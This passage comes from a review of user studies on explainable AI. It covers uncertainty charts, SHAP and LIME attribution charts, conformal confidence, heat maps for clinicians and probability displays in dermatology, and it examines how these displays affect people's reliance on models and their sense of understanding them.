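| Sulphur dioxide | +0.9 | +1.4 |
| Total | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The model that scores the wine still relies on alcohol just as much, so the suppressed chart is a less faithful picture of how it reached its score. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some users may wrongly conclude that alcohol hardly matters. They also describe a way to retrain the model to rely less on uncertain readings, but they didn't test this with people because it would have changed the predictions as well as the charts.

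### Whether people want to see the uncertainty

The researchers first interviewed 12 people at a university. Most understood the charts, but they used the uncertainty in very different ways. Some looked at the worst case and rejected a wine to be safe, while one accepted a borderline wine because its score might be above 50. Another participant thought that a low vinegar reading should improve the wine, but its bar was −0.1. Because the bar was uncertain by 1.0, she raised her own estimate to match her belief. One became less certain about the total score after seeing uncertainty on the bars, although the bars only broke down the uncertainty already printed beside the total. Another was confused that independent uncertainties of ±1.6 and ±1.0 combine to about ±1.9, not ±2.6.

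In the main experiment, 131 online workers each judged 15 wines with each of two displays. The five possible displays were no chart, an ordinary chart, Show, Suppress, and a combination of Show and Suppress. Workers could move the mouse over a suppressed chart to see the ordinary version.

Showing the uncertainty slowed people down from 15.3 to 18.3 seconds per wine and did not significantly change their trust, self-confidence, decisions or ratings of helpfulness. People made an average of 12.6 correct decisions out of 15 with ordinary charts and about 13.9 with suppressed charts. Suppression also raised trust from 1.35 to 1.92, self-confidence from 1.22 to 1.74 and helpfulness from 1.86 to 2.26, on a scale where 1 means "slightly agree" and 2 means "agree". The combined version had similar effects on trust and helpfulness but did not significantly affect decisions or self-confidence.

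But the system was on the right side of the threshold for every wine in the experiment, so anyone who always followed it would have made all 15 decisions correctly. A display that makes people follow the system more will therefore appear to improve their decisions. People with suppressed charts did give estimates closer to the system's score. Their margins of error were 3% narrower than the system's own, while margins with ordinary charts were 21% wider, although the readings were no more accurate with suppression. One interviewee thought that suppression would "eliminate the uncertainty" in the measurements. The experiment can't show whether people would notice when a bad reading had led the system to a wrong answer, and Wang and colleagues leave that question to future work.

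The effect of showing uncertainty may depend on the user. In an exploratory analysis, when people saw the uncertainty on the bars, those who said they tolerate uncertainty well gave estimates about 2.1 points from the system's score, compared with about 3.6 points for those who tolerate it less well.

### Charts for confidence in ship inspections

Bakker's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Determine and explain confidence in predicting violations on inland ships* (2020), compared a SHAP chart explaining a model's predicted probability with one explaining a confidence value from conformal prediction, a method that compares each new case with past cases. Data analysts at the Dutch transport inspectorate were building the model to predict which inland ships were breaking the rules, because there are far more ships to check than inspectors can visit.

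For each possible label, conformal prediction measures how unusual the ship would be among past ships if that label were true. Suppose only 4% of past ships were at least as unusual as this one would be with the label "no violation". The method can then reject that label with 96% confidence. This confidence in ruling out "no violation" can differ from the predicted probability of a violation.

The two numbers also had different SHAP charts. A feature usually had the same direction in both, but the confidence chart had bars about twice as long on average and gave more weight to details about fuelling and the ship's owner.

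Thirty-one employees of the inspectorate took part, including 12 who inspect inland ships. Each decided whether to inspect each of 20 ships, ten shown with each kind of chart. Bakker already knew the inspection results for these ships. The display gave the prediction, the number and the ten longest bars. The model was correct for 20 of the 30 ships in the study.

| | Probability chart | Confidence chart |
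|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 58.3% | 59.1% |
| Correct decisions when the model was right | 74.0% | 76.1% |
| Correct decisions when the model was wrong | 28.0% | 26.5% |
| Usefulness when the model was right (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.90 |
| Usefulness when the model was wrong (1 to 5) | 2.96 | 3.26 |

None of the differences in correct decisions was significant, and people did worse with either chart than if they had always agreed with the model. They felt equally sure of their decisions with both charts.

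Bakker suggests that confidence charts may be particularly useful when a model is often wrong, because people rated them more useful on its errors. The two differences in rated usefulness were significant (p = .01 and p = .04), but the tests treated ten ratings from the same person as if they came from ten people. People also didn't catch more errors with confidence charts, accepting the wrong predictions 73.5% of the time, compared with 72.0% with probability charts.

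The choice of features may have mattered more than the choice of number. Participants found the time since the last inspection and the type of ship most useful. One wrote that the fuelling figures were hard to interpret, and another saw no relation between the listed factors and the prediction. An inspector recognised some of the ships from their details and relied on memory instead.

### Ranges of feature values are not ranges of uncertainty

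Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested explanations that included intervals, but the intervals did not show how sure the model was. An ordinary counterfactual explanation gives one altered case, such as a house with a living area of exactly 90 square metres. An interval counterfactual gives a range for each feature, such as 85 to 95 square metres, within which the output would change as described. A user could easily mistake such a range for a margin of error.

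Participants estimated Dutch house prices with a model that predicts a price instead of a class. The 236 participants were split into four groups. One saw no explanation, and the other three saw SHAP scores, ordinary counterfactuals or intervals. The counterfactuals described what would lower the predicted price by €50,000.

Participants first estimated the true prices of 20 houses after seeing the model's prediction and any explanation their group received. Only the interval group's estimates were significantly closer to the true prices than those of the group without explanations. Participants then saw 20 more houses without the model's output and predicted both that output and the true price. No group was significantly better at either. Finally, for each of 30 houses, they chose whether to estimate the price themselves or let the model do it. The interval group chose the model more often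 than the group without explanations when all ten features of the house were visible, but not when three were hidden.

Röber and colleagues write that intervals are superior to the other explanations, but they found a significant difference only between showing intervals and showing no explanation, not between the kinds of explanation. The better price estimates in the first part may also reflect reliance on the model rather than understanding, because participants could see the model's price. The simulation test in the second part measures understanding more directly, and intervals did not help there.

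The paper also mentions an earlier design by Lucic and colleagues that comes closer to explaining confidence. It gives ranges of feature values for which the model's prediction would have high confidence. Participants completed the tasks correctly about 81% of the time, but that study had no comparison group.

### Putting the reasons for uncertainty into words

A language model can also explain in writing why it is uncertain. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) compared this with explaining the answer and with giving no explanation. The earlier figures on displayed certainty and self-confidence come from *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis that reprints this paper, so the two report the same experiment.

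The 208 participants judged eight claims from fact-checking websites. An AI labelled each claim true or false and displayed a certainty percentage. Participants could open the two documents it had used as evidence, and chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. They had five minutes per claim, including reading time, before the documents and explanations disappeared and they had to decide. The AI was wrong about half the claims, and its certainty was below 50% for half.

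One claim was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating as much energy as went into building it. The AI labeled this false with 31% certainty. The researchers based that score on entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the three labels (true, false and not enough information). The score can't be an ordinary predicted probability, because the most probable of three labels must have at least 33%. As with the entropy score in Cau and Spano's loan experiment, a user could easily read "31%" as a sign that the label was probably wrong.

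One group saw an explanation of the verdict, in this case that a well-placed windmill could within three years generate as much energy as it took to build. A second group saw an explanation of the model's certainty. Software first found pairs of phrases in the claim and the documents that agreed or conflicted, and the model then described how each pair affected its certainty. The third group saw only the verdict and the percentage restated as a sentence.

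| | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 32% | 39% | 36% |
| Self-confidence when certainty was high (1 to 7) | 5.87 | 5.88 | 5.88 |
| Self-confidence when certainty was low (1 to 7) | 5.68 | 5.52 | 5.68 |
| Helpfulness of the explanation (1 to 5) | 3.80 | 3.88 | 3.32 |
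| Opened both documents for every claim | 55% | 57% | 83% |

The type of explanation had no detectable effect on self-confidence (p = .652), trust, or how often people used the verdict. Warren and colleagues had expected explanations of uncertainty to reduce over-reliance, but the small differences in the second row were not significant.

People felt surer of their decisions when the AI's certainty was high (p < .001), and they used its verdict more often (63% of cases, compared with 47%). The displayed score may not fully explain these differences, because each claim had its own score and the four high-certainty claims were therefore different from the low-certainty ones. If the documents for the high-certainty claims were also clearer, people would have felt surer after reading them, whatever score the AI displayed. Participants said they had used the certainty score in 31% of their decisions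 and the documents in 68%.

Both kinds of written explanation seemed more helpful than none, but some people found the explanations of uncertainty contradictory. The windmill example shows how this could happen. One document said that a professor had *not* said a windmill would "never generate" the energy invested in it. The explanation presented the whole sentence as evidence against the claim and the words "will 'never generate' the energy invested" from the same sentence as evidence for it.

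Easy access to the documents may explain why the groups made such similar decisions. People without an explanation were more likely to read all the documents, while many people with one opened only some. The written explanations may have saved people some reading without changing their decisions. People who trusted the AI less relied more on the documents (r = −.29), and one wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

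## Attribution charts that seem easier to read than they are

People can feel sure they understand an attribution chart and still answer questions about the classifier wrongly. To find out how common this is, researchers have to ask the same people to both rate their own understanding and take a test of it. Several teams have done this with SHAP or LIME charts, and the ratings often predicted the test results poorly.

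### House prices near the decision boundary

Jalali and colleagues tested 46 people with technical training, most of whom had never used an attribution method. A neural network classified Boston apartments as low-, medium- or high-priced using five features, such as the crime rate and the number of rooms. The researchers renamed the features F1 to F5 because people in a trial run had relied on what they already knew about crime and house prices instead of reading the charts.

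Participants studied LIME or SHAP charts for three apartments that the network had classed as low-price. They then answered four questions about each of two other low-price apartments, such as which two features mattered most and how the value of feature F3 affected the probability of "low-price". The network was less confident about the second apartment, which was closer to the decision boundary, where two classes have similar probabilities and a small change to the input can change the predicted class. A right answer earned 2 points, a wrong answer lost 1, and "I do not know" scored 0.

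| Average score | SHAP (22 people) | LIME (24 people) |
|---|---|---|
| More confident prediction | 8.18 | 5.42 |
| Prediction near the boundary | 5.55 | 6.00 |

(An average above 8 is possible only if some answers counted for more than 2 points, presumably in the question that asked for two features.)

Scores fell significantly from the confident prediction to the doubtful one with SHAP charts, but did not change significantly with LIME charts. The SHAP group did much better than the LIME group on the confident prediction but lost that advantage on the doubtful one, where users have most reason to look closely. One possible reason is that the bars of a doubtful prediction partly cancel out, as person B's did, so remembering which features usually point towards a class isn't enough. But the experiment used only one apartment for each kind of prediction, and the doubtful one may have been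 harder for some other reason.

Partway through the experiment, the researchers began asking people which apartment had been more difficult. Of the 20 people they asked, 15 said the first, but none of these 15 had answered the questions about the second correctly. Everyone saw the confident prediction first, so the second apartment may have felt easier because people had got used to the charts, as one participant said. Jalali and colleagues don't report how the other five did, so it isn't clear that the 15 understood less than the rest.

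About three-quarters of participants recognized limits to their understanding, saying the charts didn't tell them enough to judge a new apartment. In the SHAP group, people with high self-confidence also tended to score well on comprehension. But in the LIME group, the median comprehension score was 10 for people with high self-confidence and 14 for those with average self-confidence.

### How rescaled bars mislead

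Eight people in the SHAP group said the changing scale of the charts had fooled them. The software fitted each axis to the bars in that chart, so it drew long bars even when every contribution was small.

For example, take person A from the income task and an invented person C, whose contributions are all a tenth as large. Suppose the software always makes the longest bar 10 centimetres long.

| | A's contribution | C's contribution | Bar length in both charts | C's bar on A's scale |
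|---|---|---|---|---|
| Married | +1.3 | +0.13 | 10.0 cm | 1.0 cm |
| Education | +0.9 | +0.09 | 6.9 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Age | +0.5 | +0.05 | 3.8 cm | 0.4 cm |
| Weekly hours | +0.4 | +0.04 | 3.1 cm | 0.3 cm |
| Occupation | +0.3 | +0.03 | 2.3 cm | 0.2 cm |
| Total with the base value of −1.1 | 2.3 | −0.76 | | |
| Predicted probability of "over $50,000" | 91% | 32% | | |

The two charts look the same except for the numbers on the axis. A's bars represent a rise in probability from 25% to 91%, while C's represent a rise from only 25% to 32%, and the classifier's answer for C is "under $50,000". Someone who compares bar lengths will think that marriage counted as much for C as for A. Confidence scores of 91% and 68% beside the charts would show that the predictions differ, but not that C's bars are ten times too long to compare with A's.

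Jalali and colleagues recommend using the same scale for every chart, but this can make small bars hard to read when contributions vary widely. If one person in the data had a contribution of 5, a scale that fitted that bar into 10 centimetres would shrink A's longest bar to 2.6 centimetres and C's to under 3 millimetres. C's chart would still correctly show that none of these features contributed much.

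### Data scientists who took the charts at face value

Professional experience doesn't reliably prevent such mistakes. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model of the census-income data. Five used SHAP, and the other six used charts from a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature and so can be drawn directly. Many didn't notice that the axes of different charts had different ranges, and misjudged how much each feature contributed.

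The researchers had planted four faults in the data. For example, they changed the ages of 10% of the high earners to 38, which produced a spike in the charts at that age, and they entered federal employment under three different names. The 11 participants caught the planted faults 11 times out of a possible 44, but on average they rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw that age 38 had the strongest effect, didn't know why, and still concluded that it "makes sense". Every participant had charts, so the study can't show whether the charts made people less careful.

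Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the feature names on the charts so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These people were no less sure than the others that they understood the charts or that the explanations were reasonable. They did have less confidence in the model, so they had noticed something odd.

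Only 5.6% of participants could accurately say what the score axis meant in a chart for a single prediction, and 54.6% didn't understand it at all. Many of them thought the scores were the model's predictions or the labels in the data. Yet people who were more confident that they understood the charts did better on four questions about reading them (correlation 0.49), so self-confidence was a reasonable sign of who could find, for example, the third most important feature.

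### Self-ratings before and after a test

People often think they know how a device such as a bicycle works until they have to explain it. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth. The illusion is stronger for mechanisms than for facts such as the names of capitals. One suggested cause is that people who can name the parts of something mistake this for knowing how the parts work together. A SHAP chart could encourage the same mistake, because it names the features and gives each a number without showing how they interact.

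*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested this with a classifier that predicted whether borrowers would miss a loan payment. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests with the predicted risk for each. Cells were red where a feature raised the predicted risk and blue where it lowered it, with darker shades for larger SHAP values. Participants could also load more requests, or invent one and see its prediction. Forty people did this with a researcher on a video call, and 107 did it alone online.

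Participants rated their understanding of the classifier several times on a seven-point scale. A rating of 4 meant knowing the relative importance of the features, and 7 meant also knowing how much individual values counted and how they might interact.

| When people rated their understanding | With a researcher | Alone online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without SHAP values | not asked | 4.33 |
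| After exploring the SHAP table | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the classifier works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering eight test questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Writing an explanation significantly lowered ratings only in the supervised group. That group spent about 11 minutes on it, compared with 7 minutes for the online group. Answering the test questions didn't lower ratings in either group, but seeing the results did. In the online group, 67% of people lowered their rating after seeing the results.

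The supervised group got 2.85 of the eight questions right on average and the online group got 2.66, compared with about 1.86 for guessing. The marking was strict, because six questions asked people to place a borrower's risk in one of five ranges, and choosing a neighbouring range counted as wrong. On average, people were a little over one range off, compared with 1.7 for guessing. Some of the final drop in ratings may therefore be disappointment at a low mark. People online tended to lower their ratings even when they got five questions right.

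Seeing the SHAP values raised the online group's ratings by only 0.42 points, and their final rating was well below the one they gave before seeing any SHAP values. So most of the overestimate was already present when people had seen only predictions. Nobody took the test before seeing the SHAP values, so Chromik and colleagues can't say how much the values improved objective understanding. With the cat and horse network, some people overestimated the network's accuracy rather than their own understanding.

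Ratings can also stay the same when performance gets worse. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Kang and colleagues (2026) had people predict how a system would judge the sentiment of sentences. At higher levels of noise, people made fewer correct predictions but rated the system just as predictable. The researchers suggest that people felt they understood the system because they could judge the sentiment themselves. Whether people saw a heat map or a bar chart did affect their ratings, although both showed the same information.

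Adding text to a chart can have a similar effect. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), explanations written by a language model significantly raised people's ratings of their own understanding and trust. Those ratings alone don't show whether people learned anything about the classifier.

### Reading more into a chart than it shows

People who are refused a loan usually want to know what to change, which an attribution chart doesn't show. John-Mathews (2021), in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, asked 400 French adults to imagine that an algorithm had refused them a €1,500 loan. One group of 100 got no explanation, and another got the SHAP values of the six facts in the application. Participants rated three statements from 1 to 7, then answered two test questions on each topic.

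| Topic | Rating, no explanation | Rating, SHAP | Right out of 2, no explanation | Right out of 2, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the algorithm | 4.06 | 4.45 | 1.06 | 1.52 |
| Changing the request to get the loan | 3.97 | 4.46 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Predicting the answer to another request | 3.93 | 4.31 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

SHAP values raised all three ratings by about the same amount, but only the first test score improved significantly. The test questions on understanding asked whether the instalment rate and years of employment had counted for or against the applicant, which SHAP values show directly. The other questions asked about different values of the features, and John-Mathews points out that people shown SHAP values knew nothing about these.

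The test on changing the request was also unusually hard. The right answer to one question was to ask for €3,500 instead of €1,000, although most people would expect a smaller loan to be easier to get. This may be why both groups scored below 1 out of 2, the score they would have got by choosing at random between the two amounts and the two loan lengths. But people who saw counterfactual explanations scored 1.05, and people who saw a simple points system scored 1.36, though the points system belonged to a different model.

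In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) tested directly whether people notice what an explanation leaves out. They showed 200 people four kinds of explanation for models that predict disease risk. One was a bar chart of each feature's overall importance to the model. For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer.

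With the bar chart, 68% of people were right about a statement they could check against it, such as that glucose was the most important factor. They did much worse on statements they couldn't check, such as that a higher body mass index and more insulin would raise the predicted risk. The bars showed how much these features mattered but not in which direction. People who wrongly drew a conclusion were also more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't draw one.

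Some of these people may have used common knowledge instead of misreading the chart. Many people know that being overweight raises the risk of diabetes, and the model may well have learned this too. But relying on common knowledge would mislead them about a model that had learned something unexpected, as the loan algorithm had.

A warning about what a chart leaves out might help, but no warning can list everything. In *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) propose pairing explanations so that each corrects the most likely misreading of the other. Suppose a chart shows cholesterol as the largest contributor to someone's predicted heart attack risk. The person may conclude that lowering cholesterol alone would be enough. A counterfactual explanation might show that slightly lower blood pressure and more exercise would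 change the prediction. By itself, that explanation could make blood pressure and exercise look like the main causes of the prediction, but the chart shows that cholesterol contributed more.

To choose a pair, they compare how much the explanations overlap. If *H*(*Y*) is the amount of information in a second explanation and *I*(*X*; *Y*) is the part it shares with the first, then

information gain = *H*(*Y*) − *I*(*X*; *Y*)

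People need some overlap to connect the two explanations, so the largest gain isn't necessarily the best. Decision rules and counterfactuals overlap too much, since both describe which feature values lead to which output, while a counterfactual for one person and a chart of overall importance overlap too little. There is no agreed way to measure *H*, so the equation is more a way of thinking about pairs of explanations than a working formula. Xuan and colleagues left user tests to later work.

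*Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes a related user test, in which software showed people which conclusions a chart couldn't support and directed them to information that answered their question. People found this more useful than a statement of the chart's limits alone, but they didn't find it significantly easier to understand.

### Surer but no more accurate

The three-stage experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* separated the effect of an explanation from the effect of the AI's answer. Twenty-seven master's students solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel in a pattern. They first answered alone, then could revise their answer after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was a heat map in one part of the experiment and a written reason in the other.

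| Stage | Accuracy | Self-confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made people more accurate, but they became more confident only after seeing the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy further. Nobody made a third attempt without an explanation, so confidence may have risen partly because people had another look at the puzzle. The figures also combine heat maps with written reasons, so they don't show the effect of heat maps alone.

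The heat maps had the same problem as the rescaled bars. The researchers made a separate map for each of the 16 panels in a puzzle and stretched each one to the full range of colours, so a panel that barely affected the AI's answer could look as red as one that determined it.

In a second experiment with 100 people, the researchers compared heat maps with a list of the AI's predicted probabilities for every possible answer. People rated the probabilities 4.42 out of 5 for clarity and the heat maps 3.43. They also gave higher ratings for understanding with the probabilities (4.21 against 3.52), but that difference wasn't significant. Neither display made people significantly more accurate than the AI's answer alone did. So a list of probabilities can make people feel they understand at least as much as a heat map can.

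### When tested understanding rises too

Charts do sometimes improve objective understanding. SHAP values helped John-Mathews's participants say which facts had counted against them. In Papantonis and Belle's study, people who saw charts answered about three more of the nine test questions correctly than people who saw only predictions.

Studies get different results partly because they ask different kinds of questions. People do better when they can read the answer off the chart than when they have to work out what a new value would do. But Papantonis and Belle's participants also did better on questions about which change would reverse a prediction, while John-Mathews's participants did not. Papantonis and Belle's participants had seen 28 charts for different people and a chart of overall importance, while John-Mathews's loan applicants had seen the SHAP values for one application. If one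 chart shows that being married raised a score, other charts can show that being single lowers it, which helps a reader predict the effect of a change.

In the experiment by Chromik et al., people had to combine all the features into a numerical estimate of risk, and seeing many cases wasn't enough for them to score well. Like the studies by Jalali et al. and Kaur et al., it had no group that took the test without any explanation. The three studies can show that people overrated their understanding, but without that comparison they can't show that the charts failed to improve it.

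Jalali and colleagues found that people improved after seeing more varied examples. When they added charts of misclassified and counterfactual apartments, correct predictions of the network's output rose from 15 out of 44 to 23 with SHAP, and from 20 out of 48 to 31 with LIME. However, people were answering the same questions about the same two apartments a second time, so practice may account for some of the gain.

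Explanations can also raise both ratings and performance when people can check them. In a third experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 80 people answered logic questions from law school admission tests. Those who saw the AI's answer with a reason written by a language model were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the answer, and they gave the highest ratings for understanding. They could compare each step of the reason with the text of the question, which an attribution chart doesn't allow.

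Attribution charts don't seem easy to everyone. In *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025), a small group of legal experts found SHAP charts and other explanations of a credit decision hard to understand and lacking in information.

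## Scores and heat maps in the hands of health professionals

Most participants in the experiments so far were online volunteers or students. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy suspected that a confidence score mainly helps people who know things the classifier doesn't, and health professionals should be such people. In medical studies, however, professionals have followed a lot of wrong advice, and heat maps have done little to prevent this. Experienced specialists change their minds less often than beginners, but they also gain less from good advice.

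### Heat maps that showed a model's bias

In a randomised trial published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether heat maps help clinicians notice when a model relies on the wrong evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration had asked developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible, so that clinicians could review it.

The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure and saw each patient's symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-ray. They then judged whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were each a cause. They assessed two patients without help, then six with a model's estimate of how likely each disease was. Half of the participants also saw a heat map over the X-ray.

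For three of the six patients, the estimates came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one model that gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. That model's heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs.

| Help | Accuracy | Change from working alone (95% confidence interval) |
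|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | |
| Standard model, estimates only | 75.9% | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model, estimates and heat map | 77.4% | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model, estimates only | 61.7% | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model, estimates and heat map | 63.9% | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Everyone who had a model's help saw its estimates, so the trial measured what a heat map adds to a score. With the standard model, heat maps added 1.5 points, less than the margin of error on either figure. With the biased models, they recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 lost points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The heat maps may therefore have done nothing or recovered more than half of the loss, but they are unlikely to have recovered all of it.

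Clinicians couldn't detect the bias from the estimates either, because a model that treats old age as a sign of pneumonia gives a high estimate for every old patient. Most of the lost accuracy came from clinicians diagnosing diseases that patients didn't have.

Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers had made the faulty maps obvious and had expected clinicians to stop relying on those predictions. People in the husky and wolf experiment did learn from heat maps that a network was using the background, but their task was to predict the network's answers. The clinicians were diagnosing a patient and had not been asked to assess the model. Some may also not have known what a bright patch on the map meant. The researchers acknowledge that other specialists might have understood the maps better, and that a web survey differs from work on a ward.

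Specialists who routinely read scans haven't clearly benefited from heat maps either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant, and it could be due to practice because the heat map always came last. The study is one of eight, about 16% of those in the review, that the reviewers judged to have a low risk of bias.

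### Stated confidence and boxes on chest X-rays

In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster and colleagues (2024) varied both the explanations and the stated confidence of a simulated AI. Their 220 participants were 132 radiologists and 88 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, most of them still in training. Each doctor examined eight chest X-rays, opening each one before seeing the AI's advice, which they could then accept, change or reject.

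The AI's advice was right for six of the eight X-rays. One group saw boxes around the parts of the X-ray that supported the AI's diagnosis. The other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease to compare with the patient's. Radiologists prepared both kinds of explanation by hand, so the boxes show what a very good attribution method might highlight.

| | Boxes on the X-ray | Typical X-ray for comparison |
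|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

When the advice was right, doctors with boxes were significantly more accurate than doctors with comparison images. When it was wrong, the difference was not significant, though there were few such cases. Based on the published counts, doctors with boxes were right on 75.7% of all X-rays and doctors with comparison images on 70.7%. Doctors with boxes therefore did about as well overall as they would have by accepting all the advice, which was right about 75% of the time.

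One X-ray showed a dislocated joint near the collarbone. All 75 doctors who received the right advice with a box diagnosed it correctly, but only 3 of the 23 who received wrong advice with a box did. Nobody diagnosed the X-rays without advice, so we can't tell how many of the other 20 would have missed the dislocation anyway.

The researchers chose the stated confidence at random between 65% and 94%. On average it was close to the AI's true accuracy of 75%, but advice with a higher score was no more likely to be right. Doctors therefore had nothing to gain from paying attention to the score, and it had no detectable effect on their self-confidence or on how useful they found the advice.

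The score may still have changed how well the explanations worked. When the advice was right and confidence was 80% or more, doctors who weren't radiologists had about five times the odds of a correct diagnosis with boxes as with comparison images. At lower confidence, the boxes gave them no detectable advantage. Radiologists, by contrast, had about three times the odds with boxes at low confidence and no significant advantage at high confidence. Prinster and colleagues suggest that confident advice with boxes especially swayed the non-radiologists, while radiologists were especially sceptical of unconfident advice with a comparison image.

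This interaction was barely significant after correction for multiple tests (p = .04). The researchers also drew tighter boxes and chose more typical comparison images in the explanations when the stated confidence was high, so the non-specialists may have responded to a more precise box rather than to the number.

The researchers measured trust by combining how far doctors followed the advice with how quickly they did so. By this measure, doctors trusted advice with boxes more, even when it was wrong. Boxes may encourage people to skip checking, but a box on an X-ray also takes less time to look at than a second X-ray, which would raise the trust measure even if doctors checked the advice just as carefully.

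### Probabilities for seven skin diagnoses

A dermatologist usually has to choose among several diagnoses, so a single confidence score leaves out how the classifier ranks the alternatives. Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, tested several ways of presenting a classifier's output for this kind of choice. Their 302 participants came from 41 countries, and more than half were board-certified dermatologists. They diagnosed photographs of pigmented skin lesions, choosing from seven diagnoses, first alone and then with one of four kinds of help:

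- the classifier's probability for each of the seven diagnoses
- its probability that the lesion was malignant
- similar photographs with known diagnoses
- the share of earlier human raters who had chosen each diagnosis

Seeing the probabilities for all seven diagnoses raised accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%. The earlier raters' votes also helped, but the malignancy score and the similar photographs did not. A doctor can't tell from a malignancy score of 84% whether the lesion is a melanoma or a basal cell carcinoma, although the score could help them decide whether to take a biopsy. People spent an average of 16.5 seconds on the similar photographs, compared with 4.6 seconds on the seven probabilities, and looked at fewer photographs as the test went on.

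This is a large benefit from probabilities without any explanation. But the classifier alone averaged 77.7% accuracy across the seven diagnoses, so people would have done about as well by always choosing the most probable diagnosis. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* reports a similar pattern with a newer model, whose class probabilities raised the accuracy of 41 clinicians from 69% to 80%, while the model alone reached 81%. In Tschandl and colleagues' study, combining the classifier's probabilities with the votes of a group of people gave an accuracy of 81.0%, compared with 73.7% for the group's votes alone and 76.9% for the classifier alone.

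Participants used the probabilities to decide whether to switch. They switched more often when the classifier's top diagnosis was much more probable than their own. Those who kept a different diagnosis had usually chosen one the classifier ranked second or third. When participants switched, they almost always switched to the top diagnosis. This somewhat supports Miller's worry that doctors who see a probability for every option will fixate on the highest one.

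The most experienced participants changed their diagnoses 14.7% of the time, and the least experienced 26.0%. The probabilities raised experts' accuracy by 13.4 percentage points when they were unsure, but had no clear effect when they were sure (−0.7 points, confidence interval −6.8 to 5.4). Beginners often accepted advice that contradicted their diagnosis, even when they had been sure of it. These figures are rough because the researchers judged how sure people were from how quickly they answered, and the expert group had only 15 members.

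### When the probabilities pointed to the wrong diagnosis

In a second experiment with 155 people, Tschandl and colleagues included photographs for which they had swapped the classifier's probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis had the highest one. People's accuracy rose by a median of 9.5 points with the unaltered probabilities and fell by a median of 6.3 points with the swapped ones. People at every level of experience were susceptible, including those with more than ten years of practice.

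People could not tell from the swapped probabilities that anything was wrong, because the wrong diagnosis received the high probability that had belonged to the right one. They also had little chance to learn to distrust the classifier, because only two photographs in each batch had swapped probabilities. Confidently wrong answers caused similar trouble for lay people in Dhuliawala and colleagues' betting game.

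Accuracy fell by only 6.3 points, so most people who had started with the right answer must have kept it. If everyone had accepted the swapped top diagnosis, accuracy on those photographs would have fallen to zero. In Prinster and colleagues' study, doctors were right only about a quarter of the time when they received wrong advice. They had looked at the X-ray first but hadn't had to commit to a diagnosis, which may be one reason for the difference. The images and the kinds of advice also differed, so the comparison can't establish this.

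Nobody in these experiments saw a heat map, but Tschandl and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps to find a diagnostic clue to teach. Across many photographs, the maps highlighted the skin around a lesion unusually strongly when the classifier predicted actinic keratosis, a growth caused by sun damage. The damage is visible in the surrounding skin, which doctors tend to ignore. After the researchers taught 189 medical students to look for this damage, the students' accuracy rose from 32.5% to 47.3% on actinic keratoses and from 55.2% to 59.1% over all seven diagnoses.

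Six of the 25 test photographs showed actinic keratoses, so the improvement on those six accounts for almost all of the overall gain. If the students had just become better with practice, they should have improved on the other diagnoses too. Experts had already worked out which feature of the highlighted skin mattered, which a heat map doesn't show by itself, so the students didn't have to interpret any heat maps.

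### Explanations for changes to a shift plan

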